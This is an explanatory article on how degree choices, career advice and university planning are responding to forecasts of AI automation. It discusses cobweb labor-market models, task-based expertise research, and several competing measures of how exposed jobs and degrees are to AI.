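# How career advice and university curricula are adapting to expected AI automation

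## How degree choices, university planning and AI forecasts are connected

Students choose what to study partly by guessing what jobs will exist when they finish. Since late 2022, they have also had to account for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly programs that write text or computer code on request. Some students now avoid subjects because they expect AI to do the work those subjects lead to. Career advisers have revised their recommendations, and universities have started AI degrees and rewritten some requirements.

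A forecast that AI will replace some kind of worker pushes students away from the matching degree. Universities then get fewer applicants and plan fewer places. Some years later employers have fewer graduates to hire, and too few if the forecast was too gloomy. In MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University, a for-profit college in Salt Lake City, says he thinks falling enrollment could eventually produce a shortage of qualified graduates. Reed sells computer science degrees, so he has an interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible. If students instead ignore a forecast that proves right, they graduate into an occupation where employers no longer need them.

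### Exposure, automation and expertise

AI exposure is the share of a job's or course's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper's week consists of ten tasks of about equal length, and AI could do or speed up six of them, such as sorting receipts or drafting payment reminders, the job's exposure is 60 percent. With that exposure, she might lose her job, or she might take on twice as many clients and earn more. Displacement risk is a narrower measure that estimates how likely AI is to replace her.

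Much depends on how the bookkeeper's employer uses the software. Automation means AI does a task in place of a person, as when the program matches every incoming payment to an invoice. Augmentation means AI helps a person produce more or better work, as when the bookkeeper still writes to the tax office but AI finds the relevant rule for her in seconds. One program can do both in the same office, which is partly why a list of tasks exposed to AI is a poor guide to how many jobs will remain.

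An entry-level job is meant for people with little or no experience in the occupation. One example is the trainee in a bookkeeper's office who spends the first year typing in receipts. Such work tends to be simple and easy to check, so it is natural to give it to AI, but it also teaches the trainee what a normal set of accounts looks like.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a tool. For example, a driver who once knew every street in town may be unable to cross it unaided after ten years of using satellite navigation. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all, as when someone learns to drive with the navigation always on and never gets to know the streets. It is probably the larger worry for students, who are at university to learn new skills.

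Oversight expertise is the knowledge needed to judge whether AI's work in a field is correct and to step in when it is not. A bookkeeper uses it when she notices that software has recorded a bank loan as income, an error her client misses because the page looks neat. Programmers need it too. Glenn Reinman, who helps run the undergraduate computer science programs at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a San Francisco Chronicle article, republished by Government Technology as *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*, that students still have to know how to check and correct code that AI has written.

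### Choosing a subject, and changing it

A US bachelor's degree normally takes four years, and many students begin it without committing to a subject. They can take courses in whatever interests them in the first year and declare a major, the main subject of the degree, in the second or third, according to Times Higher Education's *What is the difference between UK and US universities?* Colleges set their own deadlines for declaring, and MarketWatch reports that the deadline at Carleton College in Minnesota is the end of the second year. Departments with more interested students than places can restrict entry. The University of California, Berkeley, for example, changed its requirements for declaring computer science because space was limited.

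Students can also change their major after declaring one. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) followed students who started in 2011–12 and found that about a third of those in bachelor's programs changed major within three years, including 9 percent who did so more than once (*Beginning College Students Who Change Their Majors Within 3 Years of Enrollment*, 2017). Among associate's and bachelor's students together, 52 percent of those who first declared mathematics switched, compared with 28 percent of those who began in computer and information sciences (CIS), which includes computer science and related majors. These students chose their majors long before modern AI tools existed, so the figures indicate how much switching the American system allows but are only weak evidence of how many students switch now.

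British applicants have to choose a course before they arrive at university. They apply through UCAS, the admissions service that UK universities share. For courses starting in 2027, UCAS's *2027 cycle toolkit* allows up to five choices, each for a particular course, and gives 13 January 2027 as the main application deadline. Applicants then settle on a first choice and a backup by early June, according to the University of Exeter's *Undergraduate Degrees*. Teaching in the chosen subject usually begins in the first week.

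Changing course afterwards is possible but can be expensive. According to UCAS's *Changing or leaving your course*, a student needs a free place on the new course, the right entry requirements and the agreement of the departments. If the two subjects are far apart, the student may have to begin again and pay another year of fees and rent. *Change of Course*, from the students' union at the University of Warwick, describes a switch in the first two weeks as more or less seamless and a later one as likely to mean starting from scratch. The University of the Arts London's *Course transfer* says that it accepts requests up to the end of the first term or at the end of the first year, and does not allow transfers into the final year. Student Finance England, the public body that lends students their fees, covers the length of the course plus one additional year, according to Exeter Students' Guild's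 *Changes to your studies*. A student can therefore generally afford to restart once, but may not be able to afford a second restart.

An American student who reads an alarming AI forecast in the second year of university can still act on it fairly easily, but a British student usually cannot, so in Britain the reaction will tend to come from the next year's applicants.

### The delay between the choice and the job

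Under either system, students enter the job market years after choosing a degree. A British pupil who applies in January 2027 for a three-year course will be looking for work in the summer of 2030. Some courses also require particular A levels, the school-leaving exams whose subjects pupils pick at about 16, so part of the decision may have been made in 2025. An American who starts in autumn 2027 and declares a major in spring 2029 will graduate in spring 2031 at the earliest. Many take longer. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2025 Bulletin* (2025), students who began in the natural sciences or the humanities had the highest completion rates, but only 73 percent of them had finished within seven years.

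MarketWatch reports that Damia Sargent heard of Neumont from a brochure in 2022, during her last year of high school, when it was still called the Neumont College of Computer Science. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and she began her studies in 2023. By her estimate, about half of her class had dropped out after three terms. She graduated in 2026 with a computer science degree and $96,000 of debt. In October 2026 she was working as a cashier at a fast-food restaurant while looking for a job as a web developer. One graduate's story can't establish how common this is or how much AI had to do with it, but her choice wasn't careless by the standards of 2022.

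National counts show the same delay. The dot-com crash, when the share prices of internet companies collapsed, began in 2000, but the number of CIS bachelor's degrees kept rising for four more years, from 37,788 in 1999–2000 to 59,488 in 2003–04 (NCES, 2022). A student who started in the autumn of 2000 and took four years would have graduated at that peak, long after the market had turned. The count then fell by 36 percent to a low of 37,992 in 2008–09, just before technology became one of the few promising parts of the American economy.

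### From "learn to code" to AI agents

After the 2007–09 recession, student debt was climbing and families wanted degrees that led to well-paid work. Computer science looked like the safest choice, and "learn to code" became standard advice. Code.org, a nonprofit founded in 2013, spread one-hour introductory lessons called Hour of Code, and President Obama told young Americans that year that the country's future depended on their learning these skills. Job forecasts strengthened this advice. The White House projected in *New Commitments to Support Computer Science Education* (2014) that there would be 1.4 million computing jobs over ten years but only 400,000 computer science graduates with the skills to apply for them. It counted half a million open technology jobs in *A Year of Action Supporting Computer Science for All* (2016) and expected that number to more than double within four years.

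Students responded by earning more computing degrees. Bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences reached 112,720 in 2022–23, according to *Computer science has highest increase in bachelors earners* from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects records from most US colleges. Degrees in computer science proper, a narrower group, rose about fivefold between 2008 and 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Fewer students choose computer science*.

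The last students in that 2022–23 count graduated within months of ChatGPT's release. The early chatbot could write short pieces of code that a programmer then had to test and fit together. By late 2026 AI systems work as agents that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, running the code and fixing errors as they go. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI agents increasingly do entry-level software development, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), and employers' hiring for it has cooled. But a software job involves more than such tasks, including deciding what to build and dealing with the people who wanted it. Hiring data would be needed to show how far this protects new graduates.

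The advice has changed along with the tools. *Computer science enrollment is cooling* (2026), from the National Student Clearinghouse, describes how enrollment in the field is now falling. Connor Diemand-Yauman, whose nonprofit Merit America trains low-wage workers for technology jobs, told MarketWatch that the old advice "has expired." On 2 June 2026 Code.org became CodeAI, announcing the new name in *Students Know AI Will Define Their Future* (2026). Its co-founder Hadi Partovi said in a video message that computer science used to focus on coding and now focuses on AI, according to GeekWire's *Solidifying its shift to AI education, Code.org rebrands as CodeAI*.

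### Who decides, and how quickly they can change course

Students know their own interests and abilities better than anyone else, but they know much less about what a junior accountant or programmer does all day, and what they do know often comes from parents, friends and social media. Changing their minds is easy before they apply and gets harder with every term after that. They also carry most of the risk, because a university with one shrinking department usually has others that are growing, whereas most students get a single first degree.

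Advisers include school counselors, university careers staff, private consultants and, in practice, parents. David Reynaldo, who runs the admissions consultancy College Zoom, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the biggest change he had seen was among parents, who used to push their children toward computer science and now favor fields such as mechanical or electrical engineering. Professional advisers know roughly where last year's graduates ended up, which is useful but already old by the time the next student acts on it. They also hear about demand for courses. At a counselors' conference in San Jose, Cuka Acosta, the admissions director at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the biggest surprise was the university "trying to fill computer science." From this, counselors could learn what other applicants were doing but little about what employers would want in four years.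 Students who have already acted on a recommendation live with the results even if the adviser later changes it.

University leaders see applications and enrollment before anyone else and have some record of what happens to their graduates, but they are also the slowest to respond. Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College, told MarketWatch that a college that hired ten computer science professors into permanent, tenured posts five years ago can do little to shift those resources elsewhere. Buildings are also hard to adjust to demand. In 2018, Dartmouth College conceived a $200 million expansion for its computer science department, which opened in 2022, a year after the number of students declaring the major had peaked.

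Universities are slow to adapt partly by choice. Michael Clarkson, a computer science professor at Cornell University, argued that they should not react instantly to shifts in what students want, because good courses take a lot of work to develop and teachers have to learn new material. The head of another department said that his field teaches fundamentals that rarely go out of date. These arguments have some merit, since a department that had rebuilt itself around the job market of 2021 would have been rebuilding again by 2024. But it is easier for a professor with a permanent job to make this case than for a student in the second year of a four-year degree, and it only works if the fundamentals a department keeps teaching are the ones its graduates turn out to need.

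No student, adviser or university is responsible for how many people the country trains in each field. A student who leaves computer science for nursing may be making a good decision, and so may the department that then closes a course because too few students enrol, but the country could still end up with fewer people able to tell whether software is safe. Judging these changes therefore requires evidence both on whether students, advisers and universities are moving in a sensible direction, given what anyone could know at the time, and on whether enough people are still gaining the expertise to check what AI produces.

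## What economic models predict when students choose by forecast

In the 1970s the Harvard economist Richard Freeman studied what happens when students judge a profession by its current pay but join it four years later. He used American engineers, who suited the question well. Kuehn and Salzman point out that engineering has a long, rigid curriculum and that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, so a shift in demand can change pay a lot before the supply of graduates catches up.

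### Students who go by today's pay

Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) has one equation for students and another for employers. More students start engineering when engineers' starting pay is high, and fewer do when other professions pay well. Employers raise starting pay when research spending and the output of durable goods (such as cars and machinery) rise, and lower it when many engineers graduate at once.

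*Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (National Academy of Engineering, 2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 to show how engineers' pay and enrollment can cycle. Demand for engineers rose suddenly, and because there was no time to train more, pay jumped and employers complained of a shortage. The high pay attracted more students. About four years later they entered the job market together, pay dropped, and people began to talk of a glut. Enrollment then fell and the cycle began again. On a chart of pay against the number of engineers, the path circles the point where supply meets demand, like the threads of a cobweb.

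The same mechanism works in reverse when students worry about AI. Suppose that entry pay and the yearly number of graduates in a field both start at 100, and that a lasting fall in demand cuts pay by 20 points. In this example, each point that pay is below 100 reduces the number of graduates four years later by 0.8, and each graduate fewer than 100 raises pay by 0.5 points.

Pay drops to 80 at once. School-leavers see the 20-point drop, so 16 of them choose something else and only 84 people graduate in year four. The shortage raises pay by 8 points, to 88. The next school-leavers see a gap of only 12 points, so 90.4 people graduate in year eight and pay slips to 84.8. Pay is 86.1 in year twelve and settles near 85.7, with about 89 graduates a year. The first fall in graduates was therefore about five larger than the lasting one.

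The swings die out because each is 0.4 times the size of the one before (0.8 × 0.5). If that product were above 1, they would grow. With numbers like these, the cycle would fade within two decades unless something new disturbed the market, although *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes it as repeating.

The overshoot does more harm if the fall in demand is temporary. If demand has fully recovered by year four, the 84 people who graduate do well, earning 108, but employers have 16 fewer graduates than they otherwise would. Pay of 108 then attracts too many students, and 106 graduate in year eight.

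Freeman's equations fitted the history of engineering closely. Syverson's master's thesis, *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988), extended them to 1986. First-year enrollment climbed from about 30,000 to 80,000 in the 1950s, slumped in the early 1970s and peaked in 1982. Research spending and engineers' relative pay helped explain these swings, but the number of young people did not. The pattern doesn't appear in every profession with long training. Syverson describes work by Peter Pashigian, who found no cobweb among lawyers, partly because law schools added places so slowly. Universities that take years to expand or shrink a department can frustrate students, but they also dampen the cycle.

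Employers can dampen it too, by hiring people other than new graduates. The National Academy of Engineering notes that skilled workers on temporary visas can arrive within about a year, which helps employers through a shortage but somewhat disadvantages domestic students. Bound, Braga and colleagues, in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, estimate that if US firms' ability to hire foreigners had been capped at its 1994 level, computer scientists' pay in 2004 would have been 2.8 to 3.8 percent higher, and 7.0 to 13.6 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. AI could have a similar effect. If software can do some of the missing graduates' work, each missing graduate raises pay by less than the 0.5 in the example, and students have less incentive to return.

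### Students who look ahead

In Freeman's model, students don't consider what pay will be when they graduate, which seems to underestimate them. In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen instead model students as comparing expected earnings over a whole career, and they find that enrollment is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of Ryoo and Rosen's study. In it, pay depends on how many engineers there already are, so students have a reason to avoid a subject whose classes are full, because their classmates will soon be competitors. Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about what students base their expectations on, including past pay, current pay alone (which produces the cobweb) and estimates of future pay. They concluded that students look ahead, so the supply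 of engineers is less volatile than Freeman's model implies.

Students like these respond to a change in pay according to how much of it they expect to last until graduation. *Rosen Schooling Model*, an online lecture from QuantEcon, simulates this effect. If 95 percent of a pay rise carries over from each year to the next, about 67 percent of its value is left after four years of study, given that people value later money less. If only 20 percent carries over, about 0.13 percent is left and almost nobody changes plans. Longer training weakens the response further, so a given scare or boom should affect future doctors less than future programmers.

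The same idea applies to the worked example, with a third possibility added in which demand keeps falling and has cut pay by 40 by year four. The table gives the number of graduates in year four and their pay.

| Demand by year four | Students go by today's pay | Students foresee demand correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recovered | 84 graduates, pay 108 | 100 graduates, pay 100 |
| Still down by 20 | 84 graduates, pay 88 | 89 graduates, pay 86 |
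| Down by 40 | 84 graduates, pay 68 | 77 graduates, pay 71 |

Students who choose by current pay produce the same 84 graduates in all three futures. In the last one that is too many, so the cobweb model doesn't always imply that students overreact to bad news. If AI's effect on an occupation keeps growing, students who judge by current pay will be too slow to leave it.

Students who look ahead do better in the table only because they know which row they are in. If they prepared for the last row and demand recovered instead, there would be 77 graduates earning about 111, a worse shortage than the cobweb produces. Ryoo and Rosen's model allows students to make mistakes but assumes the mistakes cancel out on average. That is fairly reasonable for engineers, whose prospects followed research budgets that students could read about. It is much harder to defend for AI, where many students may be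 relying on the same few forecasts and have no earlier AI boom to learn from. Even economists struggle to spot turning points in demand, which the National Academies note show up in the data only years after they happen.

Good foresight doesn't entirely prevent fluctuations in the number of graduates. In *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006) studied scientists and engineers in Canada. They found that even when students are forward-looking, a one-time improvement in research funding first raises the number of science graduates, then leaves it below normal for a long period.

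### Which tasks the software takes over

Both models take the fall in demand as given. But whether AI lowers pay in an occupation depends on which tasks it takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology develop this point in *Expertise* (2025). They assume that an occupation combines easy and hard tasks, and that each worker must be able to do every task that machines don't.

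If software takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls as they enter.

Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their inflation-adjusted hourly pay in the United States rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

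Autor and Thompson tested whether this holds more widely by comparing 303 US occupations over the same period. They rated each task by how rare and specialized the words in its official description were, then identified the tasks that each occupation had gained or lost. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a shorter essay on the same work, they report that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18 percent and employment fell. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both jobs and pay.

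Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that the accounting figures may have another explanation, which is that computers made clerks so productive that firms needed fewer of them. A student who masters the harder work should find a job easily if jobs fell because few people could do it, but some well-qualified people will go without if jobs fell because employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The inventory figures are also open to question because online shopping was creating warehouse jobs later in the period, although a rise in demand alone would not explain why pay fell.

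Autor and Thompson apply the idea to AI in the essay. Writing routine code is a simple task for a senior software engineer, so handing it to AI should leave more time for design and raise pay. But it is the most expert part of a junior engineer's job, so Autor and Thompson predict lower entry-level pay, but possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. They also think doctors' pay may fall if AI makes diagnosis less exclusive to them, while nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) could earn more by taking on work that only doctors do now.

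In their formal model, Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the matching expertise any more. That is about right for the arithmetic in accounting software, which is almost never wrong, but it's doubtful for AI that may record a loan as income, because someone still has to know enough to notice the mistake. If checking the work takes as much knowledge as doing it, automating the hard tasks won't safely open the occupation to newcomers.

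### Specific and general education

A student who correctly forecasts the next four years still has about four decades of work ahead. Vocational education, which trains people for a particular occupation, tends to help at the start of a career. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) compares the employment rates of people with vocational and general education at different ages in 11 countries. It finds strong support for a trade-off between early gains from vocational education and lower employment later in life, especially in countries that emphasize apprenticeships. The study uses 1990s survey data and compares younger with older people instead of following the same individuals, so some of the gap may reflect differences between generations.

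A university degree can be vocational in this sense too. David Deming and Kadeem Noray compared job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), which concerns careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in 2019 and was either absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. In computer and mathematical jobs, 47 percent of the 2019 advertisements listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 percent in fields such as education and law. Python, a programming language, was among the fastest-growing skills, while Adobe Flash, once common for web animation, had become obsolete.

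In one economic model, people get better at their jobs every year but also lose part of what they know as tasks change. For example, if 3 percent of tasks change each year in computing and 2 percent elsewhere, and people learn equally fast in both, a starting pay advantage of 45 percent in computing would shrink to about 31 percent after ten years.

US earnings between 2009 and 2017 show a similar but slower decline. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers and 33 percent more by age 50. The advantage for business graduates fell from about 38 to 20 percent, while the relative pay of natural and social science graduates improved with age. Computing and engineering degrees paid very well in the long run, though less well than starting salaries suggest.

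The decline was also tied to jobs rather than degrees. People from other subjects who worked in computing or engineering saw their advantage drop from nearly 40 percent to 20 percent within a decade, whereas computing and engineering graduates who worked elsewhere gained ground as they got older. Having a skill become obsolete does not always reduce a worker's pay. Deming and Noray cite research on programmers after Apple dropped support for Flash, which found that demand for the skill collapsed quickly but programmers' pay did not fall, because they learned other tools.

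These results favor choosing a degree for abilities that stay useful when software changes, but they don't show that a general degree is better than a technical one. They also predate modern AI. If AI replaces skills faster, the early advantage of technical degrees should shrink faster, unless AI also makes new skills much quicker to learn.

### What later data could test

The order of events can help distinguish the cobweb from forward-looking choice. In Freeman's model, entry pay falls first and enrollment follows. If students leave a field while its graduates are still well paid, they must be reacting to something else, such as a forecast or older friends who can't find work. The cobweb also predicts a rebound. Most students who started in 2025 will graduate in 2029 or later, and if their class is unusually small, their entry pay should recover unless demand has fallen further. Computing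 degrees fell after the dot-com crash and reached their low just as the industry's prospects were improving, which looks like the mistake the cobweb model describes.

Testing Autor and Thompson's prediction requires separate figures for junior and senior workers, because an average would hide changes in opposite directions. Lower pay and more jobs for junior programmers would support the prediction. If their pay and jobs both fell, that would look more like ordinary displacement.

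It is early for any of these tests. Students who graduated in 2023 or earlier had no chance to adapt their degrees to AI, and the class of 2025 was the first in which many could have, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*. The group found that enrollment in the most AI-exposed degrees had grown 8 percent since 2017, even though enrollment in computer and information sciences fell 8 percent between 2024 and 2025. Enrollment in engineering, which is also highly exposed, grew.

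Most of the years since 2017 came before ChatGPT, so the longer trend is weak evidence of how students react to AI. But the split between computing and engineering is hard to explain if students simply avoid exposed subjects, and easier to explain if they are judging what AI will do to each occupation. They can't judge that from a count of exposed tasks unless the count also separates simple tasks from expert ones.

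## Scores that rate how exposed a job or a degree is to AI

Most studies of AI exposure still start from the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. It rates each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

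### From tasks to a job

A task counts as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. It gets a separate label if someone would have to build extra software around the model to do that, such as a link to a company's records. All other tasks count as unexposed.

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks of equal length. A chatbot alone could halve the time on four of them, and on two more with extra software, but AI would be little use for the rest. Her job's exposure is 40 percent if only the chatbot tasks count and 60 percent if the software tasks count too. Most later studies use a measure called beta, which gives half credit to tasks that need extra software and so puts her at 50 percent. The actual calculation also gives double weight to tasks that O\*NET calls core.

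Exposure scores depend heavily on how much credit they give to tasks that AI could help with only through extra software. In the human raters' scores, 3 percent of US workers had more than half of their tasks directly exposed, but up to 49 percent had more than half exposed when tasks needing extra software counted in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the question is how far to count software that nobody has built yet.

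The raters also knew AI better than they knew the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues rated some activities themselves and gave most of the rest to contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The contractors mostly did not know which occupation an activity came from. For example, O\*NET lists the same activity for a casino cashier who cashes checks and an online merchant who emails a receipt, but only the merchant could do it entirely on a computer. Eloundou and colleagues also had an early version of GPT-4 rate the tasks. Its labels matched the human ones for about two-thirds of tasks, and the two agreed more closely on whole occupations.

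### From jobs to degrees

A degree's score is usually the average of the scores of the jobs its graduates take. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) averages the 2023 ratings over broad groups of occupations, and these averages range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical jobs.

In a hypothetical building technology degree, 70 of every 100 graduates take computer jobs and 30 work in construction. The degree's score is 0.7 × 0.741 + 0.3 × 0.069, or about 0.54, although no graduate's job has a score near that. If the next class split evenly between the two kinds of work, the score would fall to about 0.41, even though neither the teaching nor the AI had changed.

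A degree's exposure score depends on which graduates a researcher counts, and in which years. The Economic Innovation Group applies the beta scores to census data on graduates aged 22 to 27, sorts them into 39 degree groups, and divides the groups into five bands by exposure. It uses only data from 2009 to 2019, so that neither the pandemic nor AI can affect which jobs the graduates took.

*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a similar Goldman Sachs index that estimates the displacement risk of each major. The bank's economists traced recent graduates of more than 180 majors into more than 300 occupations between 2022 and 2024, then weighted each occupation by the risk that AI will automate it. Management and quantitative methods, computer science, and statistics and decision sciences have the highest risk, while pharmacy, nursing and education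 are among the safest.

The later years describe today's job market better, but they may already reflect AI's effects. If AI pushes computer science graduates into jobs with lower automation scores, such as some kinds of manual work, computer science will look safer even though AI has hurt its graduates. This effect is probably small so far, since the Economic Innovation Group found that computing graduates worked in much the same occupations in 2023 and 2024 as before the pandemic.

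*Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a note by Jean Xiao Timmerman for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a different kind of job score. The scores come from the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, who asked freelance workers online how closely two AI applications, language modeling and image generation, relate to 52 human abilities. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on the related abilities. For each of 136 fields of study, Timmerman averaged the scores over the jobs of recent and earlier college graduates surveyed between 2013 and 2021.

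The results are in standard deviations, which measure how far a value lies from the average relative to the usual spread. Accounting is 1.58 above the average major in exposure to language modeling. Some less obvious subjects are also above average, including astronomy at 1.93 and mathematics teaching at 1.68. Education as a whole is above average too, although Goldman Sachs rates it among the safest choices. Teachers use language all day, which is enough to raise their exposure score, but that doesn't mean a school could replace them with a language model.

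### From course descriptions to degrees

*How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) scores courses directly, whereas averages over jobs don't measure what students learn. Jacob Light, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, collected course descriptions from 1,019 US colleges and used software to pick out each verb with its object, such as "analyze data" or "write essays".

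Course descriptions contain a lot of text unrelated to skills, so Light removed sentences about prerequisites and the 100 pairs most typical of course catalogs, such as "receive credit". He also kept only pairs that appear in at least one patent title or O\*NET task, which left 27,612 different pairs. This filter keeps odd catalog phrases out of the scores, but it also drops anything a university teaches that appears in neither source.

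For each of 52 fields, Light calculated what share of all the pairs each one makes up. "Analyze data", for example, accounts for 1.8 percent of the pairs in economics courses. He then multiplied each share by a score for how well AI can do that task and added up the results:

$$\text{exposure of a field} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\text{share of the pair in the field's courses}) \times (\text{AI score of the pair})$$

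The calculation is the same as for the building-technology degree, but uses tasks instead of jobs. Light uses two sets of AI scores. In his preferred set, a pair's score is the average 2023 rating of all the O\*NET tasks that contain it. The other set weights each pair by how often it occurs in the titles of about 26,000 AI patents.

Light finds that the typical field is more exposed than about three-quarters of occupations. This is not very surprising, because degrees consist largely of reading, writing and calculation, while the occupations include cooking and roofing. In the version based on the 2023 ratings, statistics, data science and computer science rank highest, followed by English and the social sciences.

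Exposure on the patent-based measure has also risen steadily since the early 2010s. Light puts this down to changes in the courses, as data analysis spread into subjects such as public health and education. Exposure can also differ between colleges for the same degree. Research universities offer more exposed courses than community colleges and teaching-focused universities, mainly because they offer more advanced courses.

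Light checked the method in three ways. Fields with similar subject matter, such as mathematics and physics, had similar pairs, and the most common pairs in each field were sensible. The hardest test was whether a field's tasks resemble those of the jobs its graduates take. Light ranked the matches between fields and occupations by similarity of tasks and again by how many graduates make each move. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31, where zero means no relationship and one means identical rankings.

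The correlation is modest, though Light reasonably argues that it couldn't be close to one, because O\*NET lists only a few tasks per occupation and people also choose jobs for pay or location. The test supports the idea that course descriptions contain some information about future work, but it covers only the tasks, not the exposure scores built on them. It also doesn't show whether graduates of highly exposed fields will do worse, and Light leaves the link to wages and employment for future research.

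Reducing a task to a verb and an object, such as "analyze data," also removes most of its context. A first-year student making a bar chart and a doctoral student working out why a medical trial gave a misleading answer are both analyzing data, so both tasks get the same score.

### Scores based on actual use

All of these scores are based on what AI could do, or on what people judge it to be related to. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has a measure called observed exposure that combines the 2023 ratings with records of what people ask Claude to do. A task counts only if the 2023 ratings marked it as feasible and Claude's records show enough work-related use of it. It gets full weight if people hand the whole task to Claude and half weight if they work on it together with Claude.

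Suppose Claude's records show people using it for three of the bookkeeper's six feasible tasks, handing over two completely and doing one jointly with it. Her observed exposure is then 2.5 out of ten tasks, or 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on the beta score.

The gap is large in real occupations too. AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33 percent in usage data from 2025. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers had none. Some of this reflects who uses Claude, which is especially popular for coding, and the data don't include people who use other tools, such as a lawyer with a specialized legal program.

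Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task the 2023 ratings marked as unexposed can never count toward observed exposure, however often people now use AI for it. Only 3 percent of the use in Anthropic's earlier records was for such tasks, so the distortion was small then, but it will grow if AI gets better at work the raters ruled out.

For the latest edition of the company's Economic Index, published in June, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their job AI could do entirely on its own (Anthropic, 2026). Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical scores, but rose with both. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Many experienced workers said that AI lacks the judgment and knowledge of context their jobs require. A job's average score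 may therefore understate exposure for new graduates, the people students should compare themselves with.

Around 30 percent of these users had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees. People who use Claude a lot may also know better than others what it can do, or may like it more.

### Where engineering ends up

Engineering has a high score in some of these measures and a low one in others.

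| Measure | What it scores | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Innovation Group | Whether AI could speed up the tasks in young graduates' jobs | High |
| Federal Reserve, language modeling | Abilities that graduates' jobs rely on | Slightly below average (−0.15) |
| Federal Reserve, image generation | Abilities that graduates' jobs rely on | Highest of nine broad fields (1.67) |
| Goldman Sachs, in Lichtenberg | Risk that AI will automate recent graduates' jobs | Low |
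| Light, 2023 ratings | Tasks in course descriptions | Lower than many fields |

The scores disagree partly because they cover different types of AI. Engineers probably score high on image generation because they need to picture objects in space and work from drawings. A high score does not mean that an image generator can design a bridge, though, and a score based only on language leaves out the visual part of the job.

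The Economic Innovation Group and Goldman Sachs also measure different things, exposure in one case and displacement risk in the other, so they could both be right about engineering. AI may well be able to halve the time an engineer spends on reports and calculations, which raises the job's exposure, but the employer still needs someone to inspect the site and take responsibility for the design.

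Finally, some engineering graduates take programming or management jobs. This raises the degree's score when researchers average exposure across graduates' jobs, but doesn't affect Light's measure, which is based on course content. The measures also differ on business, which Light places among the less exposed fields and the Economic Innovation Group places among the highly exposed ones.

Researchers with similar enrollment figures can disagree about whether students are avoiding degrees exposed to AI, partly because exposure scores differ. Engineering enrollment is growing, so students appear to be moving toward exposed degrees if engineering scores high and away from them if it scores low.

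### Old ratings and new AI

The 2023 raters were thinking of the chatbots of that time, not today's agents. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since updated) scores every job separately for each stage of AI, with chatbots from March 2023, models that reason through problems from January 2025 and agents from January 2026. It uses the same list of subtasks for every stage, so a change in a job's score reflects a change in AI rather than in the job's description. Studies that apply the 2023 ratings to employment in 2026 don't account for these changes in AI.

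*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) had AI models rate the tasks again using recent evidence about AI and details about the workplace, such as whether the work has to happen in person. The models marked many more tasks as unexposed than GPT-4 had, even though AI had improved greatly. The paper's explanation is that the earlier ratings credited AI with time savings in doubtful cases. It calls old scores "dated measurements of a moving capability frontier".

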